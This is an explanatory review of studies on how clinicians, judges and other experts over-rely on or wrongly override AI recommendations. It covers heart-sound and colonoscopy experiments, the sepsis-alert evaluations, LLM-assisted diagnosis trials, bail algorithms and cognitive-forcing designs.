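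## How over-reliance develops

In an experiment with planted errors, people usually judge a new system's output within a single session. At work, an expert may use the same system for years, and her experience with it affects how closely she checks it. Over-reliance can then develop in steps that each seem reasonable. Because the system is usually right, checking it rarely turns up a mistake, so the expert gives more of her attention to other work. She then overlooks some of the system's errors, and because she never learns of them, she has no reason to trust it less.

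### Why people check less

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of automation bias and of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it seems to be working. Complacency occurred when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias affected both individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. They conclude that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both.

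Checking a reliable system brings very little visible reward, so people may stop checking without the fault of character that the word "complacency" suggests. Suppose a radiologist checks an output by examining the case afresh, which takes two minutes and always reveals any error.

| AI error rate | Average checks to find one error | Time spent on those checks | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
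|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 minutes | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 2,995 |

Spending 33 hours to catch one missed cancer may still be worthwhile for the patients, but the radiologist makes an average of 999 checks that change nothing for each one that does. If she recognised only half of the errors she checked, she would need twice as many checks, on average, to catch one.

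Checking less also makes the AI look better than it is. Suppose the radiologist handles 50 outputs a day, the AI is wrong in 1% of them, and she checks one in ten. Over 20 working days, the AI makes about ten errors and she finds one. If she divides that one error by the 1,000 outputs she handled instead of the 100 she checked, the error rate looks like 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Even if she found no errors in 100 checks, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

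People may also not realize that the AI has misled them. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 crossover study in which nearly half of the errors that clinicians made with AI were associated with automation bias. All the clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

An expert can check an AI's outputs less often without over-relying on it. If the AI is more accurate than she is, and she can't tell which of its outputs are wrong, her checks may add little. But the AI may become less accurate, perhaps because a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients, and an expert who has stopped checking no longer collects the evidence that would reveal the change.

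### A heart-sound AI that gradually failed

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI starts to fail. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a visual display of the sound and an AI recommendation. According to the instructions, the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

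The researchers had in fact set the recommendations by hand, so that they became less reliable with each block of ten recordings. The last column of the table is a calculation of how often a physician who is right 80% of the time would expect to disagree with the AI.

| Block | Correct outputs | False alarms | Misses | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
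| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

In the last block, the researchers also combined the sound from one recording with the display from another, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. Requiring people to judge first is a form of "cognitive forcing", which aims to make them think before they see the AI's recommendation. The second group's first answers also show how accurate people were without help.

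Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, while the judge-first group's unassisted accuracy did not change significantly. In the first block, participants using the AI were less accurate than the AI would have been alone. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it.

Every output in the last block was wrong, so the participants' accuracy of 58% means that they followed the AI in 42% of cases. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

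Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. By the third block, the judge-first group was significantly less confident in its first answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Its trust in the AI was not significantly lower until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to question their own judgement when the AI contradicted it.

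That reaction would be reasonable in any single case. Suppose a physician believes she is right 80% of the time and the AI 96% of the time, and that their errors are independent. She would expect to be right and the AI wrong in 3.2% of cases, and the reverse in 19.2%, so the AI should be right in six out of seven disagreements. The number of disagreements should make her suspicious, because she would expect about two in every ten recordings but would have four or five in the middle blocks and eight in the last. Even then, she might blame difficult recordings or her own tiredness, and participants were never shown the correct answers.

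The evidence that confidence fell faster than trust is fairly weak. Across all participants, confidence after seeing the AI's output fell by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust fell by 0.37. The claim depends on when each fall became statistically significant, but trust ratings varied more between people and participants gave them less often, so a fall of the same size would have been harder to detect in trust. Schlicker and colleagues describe their interpretation as exploratory.

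Judging before seeing the AI's output did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the judge-first group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's output first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so anyone who changed an answer to match it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Evidently, people don't always stand by a judgement they have already made. But the difference between the groups is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because it comes from 24 people in each group and ten recordings.

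Schlicker and colleagues state several other limits:

- More than a third of participants were still in training, although experience did not affect the results.
- Participants did one isolated task in a laboratory, without a patient or other clinical information.
- The AI's decline was rapid and continuous, whereas real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go.
- The blocks always came in the same order, so their order may have affected the results.
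- The mismatch between sound and display may explain some of the results in the last block.

They add that tiredness, time pressure and competing demands would probably make a malfunction harder to notice in practice. The experiment is also a poor test of the attention account, because participants had no competing task and only ten recordings to get used to a reliable AI. Deference to a system with high published accuracy explains the participants' behaviour better than wandering attention does.

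### Repeating the AI's errors after it is gone

People can also learn an AI's errors and repeat them when they work without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which students or members of the public diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue samples. The diagnosis depended on whether dark or light cells were more common in the image. Participants first had to show in practice trials that they could apply this rule.

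They then classified 60 samples with recommendations from a simulated AI. The AI was right about 50 of them but always wrong about one type of sample, in which one colour only narrowly outnumbered the other. No sample of that type appeared among the first ten, so the AI was right about all ten. The researchers then switched off the AI, and participants classified another 25 samples by themselves.

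The third experiment, with 243 participants, included a group that never had AI help. The table shows how often each group misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Group | While the AI was on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning that AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The task was easy, so the AI caused nearly all of the errors in the first phase. Both groups with AI help made more errors on the second five samples of this type than on the first five, which suggests that reliance grew within a single session. After the AI was turned off, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it.

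More than 80% of the participants who used the AI in the third experiment said they had detected errors. They estimated the error rate at about 20%, and the actual rate was 17%. Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not protect them from over-reliance, because they also needed to know which outputs were wrong.

The AI's errors probably carried over because they were consistent. Users can learn a rule from an AI that always labels a certain kind of sample as diseased, but not from random errors. Participants also saw new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. Those who had used the AI were more likely than the others to classify these samples in the direction of the AI's error.

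Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this carry-over, because the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups also did not differ significantly from each other once the AI was off, so the third experiment is only weak evidence that the warning worked. The second experiment, with 198 participants, is more convincing. Warned participants misclassified about 17% of these samples with the AI and 14% after it was turned off, compared with about 30% and 28% for unwarned participants. This conflicts somewhat with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions don't prevent automation bias, although the warning only reduced the bias.

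The final test came straight after the AI was switched off, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. Experienced doctors may also have firmer habits than people who have just learned an invented rule. But Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' own decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions.

If the same thing happens in hospitals, a clinician who has used an AI for a long time will share more of its errors and so be less able to correct them. Testing staff without the AI would also understate its effect, because their unassisted judgement would already have changed.

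### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

People may also lose skills they no longer practise, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

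In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, and they then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the software was introduced. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

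The study was observational and had no comparison centre without AI, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed to the drop. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were 60 or older, the odds of detection were still 31% lower. That adjustment can't remove differences the researchers didn't record, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

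Budzyń and colleagues found no fall in the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, with 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. If the fall in detection was real, it may have mainly involved less dangerous growths. In their reply to letters, they describe the study as hypothesis-generating, and Sánchez likewise classes such before-and-after comparisons as a signal that needs further testing.

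Even if the fall was real, it might reflect a change in habit rather than a loss of ability. In one of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI, and infer that endoscopists wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. Someone with that habit would do worse on a day without AI but might soon recover if the AI were removed permanently.

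van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, interpret the result as "skill reallocation". On this view, endoscopists practise detection less because the AI does it reliably, and direct their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They regard this as unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. But the Polish data show only that detection fell, not that the endoscopists did anything else better.

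A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
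| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they used it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Six of the 13 endoscopists found such polyps less often after using AI than before, five found them more often, and two about as often.

Both studies' findings may be correct. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted performance, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in detecting smaller ones. And because AI did not improve the results of the trial's experienced endoscopists, they may never have relied on it much.

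The trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill either. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly 5 percentage points. For the inexperienced endoscopists, the average dates of the first and last phases were about a year and a half apart, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Some of them also performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

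Two other studies are more encouraging but share some of these problems. Okumura and colleagues found that endoscopists' detection without AI did not decline over three years in which they also used AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes this as a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that the endoscopists may simply have improved with time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that those who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies. This is some evidence against the concern that trainees who learn with AI never develop the skill, but the group was very small.

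Even a temporary decline in unaided skill would make trials of AI harder to interpret. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the same endoscopists worked both with and without AI, and exposure to it had worsened their unaided performance, part of that gain would only offset the decline. No one has measured how much of the gain this could explain.

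### Workload and time to check

Using AI often increases the number of cases that a person has to review. Suppose the radiologist in the earlier example has 100 minutes a day, enough to spend two minutes checking each of the AI's 50 outputs. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, it would make an average of 2.5 errors in a five-day week, and she would find them all. If the number of outputs doubled but her time did not, she could check only half of them properly. The AI would then average five errors a week and she would miss half of them, although neither its accuracy nor her skill had changed.

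A manager who introduces AI to save time may be counting on people to check less. Saadeh and colleagues warn that pressure to be productive can lead clinicians to adopt recommendations with little or no assessment. They add that automation may not reduce fatigue if it adds alerts or verification tasks that feel like rubber-stamping.

Routine records may not show whether reviewers are checking less. Suppose a software firm uses AI to double the number of code changes its developers make, and the share it later reverses stays the same. The number of reversals would still double. The share would also leave out errors that nobody noticed or that developers fixed without reversing the change.

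## When experts reject correct AI output

An expert who knows that an AI makes mistakes may follow it less often. She will then reject some correct output, and when her own judgement is wrong, she has under-relied on the AI. This failure can be as common as over-reliance. In the four cases where Campagner and colleagues found the AI more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians usually kept their own wrong answer when the AI was right. Arbitrators in the London screening study also overruled some of the AI's correct recalls.

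### How a remedy for one failure can worsen the other

Training and warnings often change how willing people are to follow an AI in general. The expert in the screening example switched to the AI's answer in 80% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 30% of those where it was wrong. If a course persuaded her to trust the AI more and raised both rates by 10 percentage points, her misses among 10,000 people would fall from 8 to 7, but her false alarms would rise from about 421 to 470. A course on the AI's weaknesses that lowered both rates by 10 points would leave her with 9 misses and 371 false alarms. To reduce both kinds of error, a course would have to help her tell correct output from incorrect output.

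*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how 46 physicians in dermatology used an LLM's answers when shown the sources it cited. For each of 16 questions, the physicians gave an answer, saw the LLM's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only the LLM was right at first.

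| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right: corrected the answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, LLM wrong: kept the answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Looking for a supporting source was sensible, because the LLM was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw one and on 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time.

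Making every answer look well supported would therefore have reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance. If physicians had always responded as they did when they saw support, they would have corrected about 131 of their mistakes instead of 110, but also given up about 31 correct answers instead of 17. The change would have produced a net gain in this study because cases where only the LLM was right outnumbered cases where only the physician was right by 171 to 48. If the two kinds of cases had been equally common, it would have done more harm than good. The calculation assumes that seeing support caused the physicians to switch, which the study can't establish because it didn't assign supporting sources at random.

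### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight experts give to AI output. In their experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimated the probability of each abnormality. For some readings they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers had no definitive diagnosis for most patients, so they measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialist chest radiologists.

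The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its output and a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's output, their estimates moved 18% closer to it. Their average accuracy did not improve, although 48% of them did better with the AI.

The average obscures opposite effects. Assistance improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. It also improved the performance of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened that of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

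To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources. It uses log odds, a way of expressing probabilities that allows independent pieces of evidence to be added together:

*Log odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log odds from the radiologist's own reading*

A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would first remove from the AI's evidence anything she already knew, then give both terms a weight of 1. Suppose she thinks an abnormality is 50% likely, and the AI provides new evidence against it at odds of nine to one. Her estimate should fall to 10%. If she gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, her estimate falls only to 36%.

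Underweighting alone can't explain why assistance did harm. A radiologist who makes only that mistake still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, so she should end up at least as accurate as before. The model that best fits the data includes a second mistake, a form of correlation neglect, in which radiologists treat the AI's output as independent of their own reading.

This second mistake can move an estimate the wrong way. Suppose one patient in ten has the abnormality, and the AI gives a probability of 40%. Compared with the average patient, that is cause for concern. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow that would normally lead the AI to give 70%, then 40% should make her less worried. If she instead counts the 40% as separate evidence, she becomes more worried. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their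 estimates on average, although correct use of the output would have lowered them.

A poor opinion of the AI doesn't seem to have caused the underweighting. Before starting, the radiologists read about how the AI had performed compared with other radiologists and saw its output for 50 example patients. Only 16% considered the AI inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of liability made the radiologists unwilling to rule anything out, but the radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent.

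Advising radiologists to trust the AI more would probably help when the AI was confident, but it would also increase the harm when the AI was uncertain, as long as radiologists counted the same evidence twice. The sizes of these effects may be different for newer systems, because the AI was an academic model from 2019 that was given only the X-ray.

### Doctors who use language models

An LLM gives its output in words, often with reasons, which might make correct output easier to accept, but the results of an early trial were discouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for the half who could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, and 74% for the other half. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

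The trial didn't record whether doctors ignored better advice from GPT-4, although its result became well known as an example of this. As Sánchez points out, nobody tested the proposed explanations, which include poor prompts and the dismissal of correct suggestions. The researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 on its own, whereas the doctors wrote their own prompts, so some doctors may never have received a correct answer to reject.

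Later trials showed doctors the AI's answer. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on kidney cases with 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists. It also reports the results of the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the model answered before or after the clinician. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between unaided doctors and the AI was closed by the assisted doctors.

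| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 88% | 71% |

The AI-alone figure for Chanda and colleagues is calculated from their counts. The comparison is rough because the trials used different cases and scoring methods. Still, doctors gained far more in the three recent trials, though they remained less accurate than the AI alone in all of them.

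In the kidney trial, doctors with access to GPT-5 first answered without it, then saw its suggestion and could revise their answer. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, but they corrected only 85 of these answers (48%). If they had accepted all 178 correct suggestions, they would have been right about 90% of the time, well above GPT-5 alone. The doctors therefore knew enough that they and GPT-5 together could have outperformed either alone, but they rejected too many of its correct suggestions.

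The doctors were also rarely misled. Only one of their 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This somewhat overstates how well they resisted wrong suggestions, because the 69 answers include cases in which GPT-5 may have agreed with the doctor. Experience, specialty and confidence in AI made no clear difference to how much doctors benefited, but the trial was too small to rule out such differences.

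Doctors do accept LLM advice in some settings. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. After the physicians saw GPT-4's advice, their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. But the experiment covered a single case and had no group that answered twice without AI. A later version of ChatGPT sometimes recommended a different answer to the first question, so physicians who followed that version's advice as readily would not always have improved as much.

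Results also vary between tasks. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored higher on treatment decisions than those with conventional resources. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, physicians who saw an LLM's standard output were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without it, but the confidence interval was −2 to 12 points.

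As in the screening example, the same habit of rejecting advice does more harm as the AI improves. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), physicians scored 67 out of 100 for their choice of diagnostic tests, while four leading LLMs scored between 72 and 90.

### False alarms, misses and ignored alerts

Some systems interrupt only when they detect a problem. A nurse who works with one must learn how to respond to an alert and what to conclude when there is none. False alarms and misses affect these two habits differently.

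If most alerts turn out to be false, a nurse learns to answer them slowly or dismiss them unread, including the few that matter. If she discovers that the system misses problems, she has reason to check patients herself when it gives no alert, but not to ignore the alerts it does give. Those checks take time but can catch what the system overlooked. In a 2007 laboratory experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that an automated aid prone to misses mainly changed how people responded when it gave no alert. An aid prone to false alarms changed how they responded both to alerts and to their absence, and it harmed their overall performance more.

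This seems to conflict with the eye-tracking experiment, in which mammogram readers searched less when the AI marked nothing. The difference may be that those readers never learned which cancers the AI had missed. False alarms usually come to light sooner than misses, so people tend to distrust a system's alerts well before they distrust the absence of an alert, even if the misses are more dangerous.

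Most software that checks prescriptions follows fixed rules, and hospital clinicians have long ignored many of its alerts. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct. In a 2014 study of outpatient clinics, Karen Nanji and colleagues judged about half of overrides to be appropriate. A high override rate can mean that clinicians are ignoring good advice or that the software gives poor advice.

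The Epic Sepsis Model illustrates the second possibility. Epic supplies electronic record software to many US hospitals, and the model uses patients' records to estimate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold they studied, the model would have raised alerts in 18% of stays but detected only a third of the sepsis cases.

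| | Chance of sepsis |
|---|---|
| Before any output | 7% |
| After an alert | 12% |
| With no alert | 5% |

An alert therefore added little information, and the absence of one added even less. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. That may be worth doing because sepsis can kill quickly, but a nurse who dismissed most of these alerts would usually not have been rejecting a correct one.

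The timing of alerts also matters. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, where 50% would be chance. It did so 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently largely detecting doctors' own suspicions. A doctor loses nothing by dismissing a correct alert about a patient she is already treating. Both evaluations concern the original model. The revised version that Epic released in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients, may perform differently.

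Clinicians may also ignore good alerts. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses an LLM tool that reviews clinicians' notes during a visit and gives a green, yellow or red result. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study that OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, clinicians in early tests began to ignore alerts if the threshold was too low. Red alerts appeared so often for gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed the criteria. At first the tool also displayed nothing when it found no fault. Clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming, so Penda added a green tick.

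Even after these changes, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer visits with an unresolved red alert in the first month than colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda's reviewers considered the alerts generally good, but clinicians may have left them unresolved for reasons other than disbelief. The system was slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine.

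Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers, and the rate fell substantially. But this measure rewards clinicians for resolving alerts, whether or not the alerts were right. If the tool's advice became worse, the same incentive would encourage over-reliance.

A later randomised trial in the same network added no such incentives. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, asked an expert panel to review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

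The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified. Even if all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully were among them, 521 of the other 805 were unjustified too. This is strong evidence of under-reliance in ordinary care, at least by the panel's standards. It doesn't show that more patients would have recovered if clinicians had followed more of the advice. The trial, mentioned earlier, found no significant difference in treatment failure, although the researchers had designed it to detect a halving of the rate.

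### Judges who override an algorithm

Outside medicine, it can be hard to tell whether an override was right, because the decision determines what anyone can observe afterwards. When a bail judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether he fails to appear or is arrested again. If the judge detains him, nobody finds out what he would have done.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases from a large US city where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. The 62 judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

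A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends will usually see less misconduct among those she releases, even if she is no better at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. She had detained some of those 80, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and more lenient judges had released similar defendants.

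On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% could have improved their results by overriding it at random.

The best judges and the rest overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. The two groups also had similar experience, although the best judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the best judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the rest gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

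Making judges follow the algorithm more closely may not improve decisions much. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that shortly before facing re-election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

These results assume that, at a given release rate, judges should aim only to minimise pretrial misconduct. The law in this city does direct judges to do that, and the findings were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. In a court with broader aims, an override that looks like a mistake by this measure might have a legitimate purpose.

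### Screeners and officials

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide a more favourable example. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate, helped by a score that estimates the child's risk. For a time, a technical fault corrupted some of the data behind the score, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

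The screeners had started to take the scores into account, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they knew what the caller had told them and could look up the family's records, so a badly wrong score may well have seemed out of place. Bail judges had the same freedom to disagree and mostly used it badly, so that freedom alone can't explain why the screeners did better.

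People may also accept or reject advice because of whom it concerns. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" for following advice when it fits a stereotype about a group and disregarding it when it doesn't. They tested for it in Dutch experiments about hypothetical decisions on teachers' jobs. In a sample of 904 members of the public, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when the teacher was from an ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

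The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the timing explains this. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, so the officials may have been unusually alert to bias. The experiments are therefore evidence that selective adherence can occur, but not that officials generally behave this way. Where it does occur, an agency could have a reasonable override rate overall while its staff corrected the system's errors for one group but not for another.

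### When overrides help

Overrides are more likely to help when the person knows something relevant that the system doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues' AI used only the X-ray, and when radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, their estimates moved 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. A persistent cough, for instance, can make pneumonia a more likely explanation than cancer for a pale area on the image. The child welfare screeners had information from the phone call, and the best bail judges seem to have used facts that the algorithm left out well.

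Extra information isn't enough, though, because the weaker judges had it too. Angelova and colleagues cite other research with similarly mixed results. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse recruits, and when doctors departed from guidelines for a heart rhythm disorder, they usually had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, possibly because they know when the guidelines don't apply.

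To learn which facts justify an override, people need to find out how their decisions turned out. Bail judges get this feedback for only some of their decisions. They are likely to remember a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but they never find out that a defendant they detained would have caused no trouble. Angelova and colleagues found that after a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. These judges seem to have wrongly generalised from one memorable case.

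The evidence for feedback is weaker than the evidence for extra information. None of these studies gave some experts feedback on their overrides and withheld it from others. Berger and colleagues found that pairs did better with feedback, but their comparison wasn't randomised either. The opportunity to learn from overrides also differs between fields. A screening programme can eventually find out whether a woman had cancer after a radiologist rejected the AI's recommendation to recall her, but a court can't find out what a detained defendant would have done if the judge had followed a recommendation to release him.

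## Ways to make reliance more selective

Feedback on past overrides comes slowly or, in some fields, never, so designers have also tried remedies that work while the expert is still deciding. These remedies change when she sees the AI output, what accompanies it, or whether she sees it at all.

Like training and warnings, these remedies have to widen the gap between an expert's use of correct output and her use of wrong output. A remedy that makes her follow all output less can still do this, provided the drop is larger for wrong output. Whether she makes fewer errors overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is usually right, a small drop in her use of correct output affects far more cases than a large drop in her use of wrong output.

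### Judging before seeing the output

The most common form of cognitive forcing, which the heart-sound experiment also tested, is to have the expert commit to an answer before she sees the AI output. Otherwise she may anchor on the output and look mainly for evidence that supports it. Having her own answer also lets her see where she and the AI disagree, and those cases deserve a closer look.

An early experiment gave encouraging results. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online volunteers to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers with a short explanation, but it picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. In the ordinary designs, volunteers saw the suggestion immediately. In the three forcing designs, they either answered first and could then revise, waited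 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table shows how often they found the right ingredient.

| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong AI suggestions that volunteers followed from 64% to 48%. Their accuracy rose by 19 points when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. The averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing therefore made them more selective, but their overall accuracy barely changed. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time and people had responded in the same way, forcing would have lowered their overall accuracy by about 4 points.

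Volunteers also found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues report that, on the task as a whole, forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people who enjoy it less improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient.

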